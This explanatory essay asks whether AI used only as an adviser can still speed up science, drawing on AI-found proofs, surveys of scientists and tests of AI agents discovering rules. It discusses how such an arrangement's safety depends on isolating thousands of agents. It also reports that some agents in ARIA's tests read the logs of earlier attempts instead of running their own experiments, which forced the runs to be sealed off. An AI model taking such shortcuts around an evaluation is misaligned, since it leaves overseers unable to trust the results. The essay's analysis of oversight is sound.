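In mathematics, ideas can usually be tested by calculation, without physical experiments. A computer can check whether a number is prime by dividing it by smaller numbers. The program FunSearch, for example, used a language model to write short programs and a second program to score them, then fed the best ones back to the model to improve. It found the largest improvement in 20 years to a known limit on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line.

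Its successor AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement on the standard method in 56 years. DeBardeleben also counted changes to a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a limited number of steps. In 2026, people and their AI systems had broken 192 records by 7 October, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. He warns that the records of earlier changes are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause.

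In September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but some of the others may contain errors.

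So research can find important unknown solutions without any person or machine acting in the physical world. Machine-checked proofs are also advice that nobody has to take on trust.

But the systems that found these proofs were agents. As many as 10,000 of them worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, for 88 hours according to Live Science. That is up to 880,000 hours of work. If each agent had taken one action a minute, a person approving every action could have had more than 50 million to read. The agents had to decide for themselves which ideas to pursue, which programs to run and when to give up.

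Whether this counts for or against advisory-only AI depends on where one draws the system's boundary. OpenAI's system as a whole took in a problem and put out a proof, which is information for people, but inside it thousands of agents were pursuing a goal. The arrangement stays advisory only as long as those agents can't affect anything beyond the computers set aside for them, so its safety depends on that isolation. A system like LawZero's is meant to be safe even if the isolation fails, but nobody has used one to prove a major theorem.

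Agents that search hard for an answer also look in places their designers didn't intend. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asked AI agents to discover the laws of invented worlds. Some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of running their own experiments. No one had told them to ignore the logs, and a good scientist would have read them too, but Rowstron and Chadha had to seal off each run before they could trust the results.

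### Ideas waiting for a bench

When a solution depends on how living cells or real materials behave, someone who thinks faster soon has to wait for experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), by the journalist Peter Hall, about 44% of them thought their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. These figures reflect the scientists' own impressions, and frequent AI users may be over-represented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

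We would expect a growing backlog if AI supplied ideas faster than people could test them. But an AI agent wouldn't necessarily clear it, because much of the testing requires manual work, animals or time on scarce instruments, and an agent without those would have to wait for them too.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses Amdahl's law to argue that if reading and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. That is correct for a single project, but it leaves out the benefit of choosing better projects. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and one idea in fifty works, so it can expect a success every five years. With an adviser whose suggestions worked one time in ten, it could expect one every year without running more tests.

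There is some evidence that AI can find unknown solutions without acting. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two from his own reading and experience, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his showed a benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. In another case, the microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem about how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. It returned five explanations in two days, and its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had spent most of a decade working out and had not yet published.

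In both cases the AI proposed ideas and people tested them, as the argument for advisory-only AI requires. But five drugs is a very small sample, and Google DeepMind has an incentive to publicise its successes. Penadés could also recognise the right explanation because he already had the evidence for it. A team starting from the list of five explanations would still have had to do the experiments.

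### What it costs to put people at the bench

Waiting for a person adds relatively little time to a search when the experiments are slow. Suppose a search takes 20 experiments in a row, and a person needs a day to approve and set up each one. If an experiment takes an hour, the search lasts about three weeks with the person, while a robot that needed no approval could finish it in 20 hours. If an experiment takes a week because cells have to grow, the search lasts 160 days with the person and 140 without. If each experiment is a trial that follows patients for three months, the person adds about 1% to the total time.

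Rowstron and Chadha's tests give some idea of how many experiments an AI needs. Their system, Albert, splits the work among several AI agents. One proposes theories, another picks the most useful one to test, and a "technician" runs the chosen experiment on simulated instruments and is told not to make its own plan. Each of the five simulated worlds had about five rules that differed from Earth's, so the models couldn't rely on remembered answers. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two there, but it found every relationship in the cause-and-effect world. Neither model found more than three rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

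Those scores are somewhat generous, because each is the best of three attempts and wrong rules weren't penalized. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested. Still, the scores show that AI systems can find rules nobody has written down, provided they can choose their experiments and see the results. They don't show that the AI has to run the experiments itself. A human could take the technician's place, which would make Albert an adviser.

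However, the human would have to run many experiments. In a second test, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients, with a small penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could also write their own programs, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average, while Gemini 3.1 used about 159 and found better mixtures. At one experiment a day, GPT-5.4's search would take five weeks and Gemini's more than five months. A laboratory might tell the AI to run fewer experiments, but it would then probably get a slightly worse material.

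Robots could remove most of that delay, but only in some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly do certain chemistry experiments, but that anything involving animals is much harder. Such laboratories are also expensive, and Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, concedes that automation can't speed up a cell line or a chemical reaction. Some evidence can't be produced on demand. An astronomer studying how a certain kind of star explodes has to wait for one to explode, whether or not her AI can control the telescope.

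Having people carry out the experiments has a benefit as well as a drawback, since an experiment is an action and can do harm. A chemist who has to mix the ingredients herself may notice that they would explode, and an ethics committee can refuse a trial.

The pressure to let the AI act is therefore strongest where experiments are quick, cheap and easy to automate, as in much of materials chemistry. Even there, people can keep control without approving every test. DeBardeleben describes laboratories in which AI agents control instruments "within approved limits". A chemist could set the permitted ingredients, temperatures and quantities, let the machine run a hundred tests overnight, and read the results before allowing the next batch. The AI would still be an agent, but only within the limits the chemist had set.
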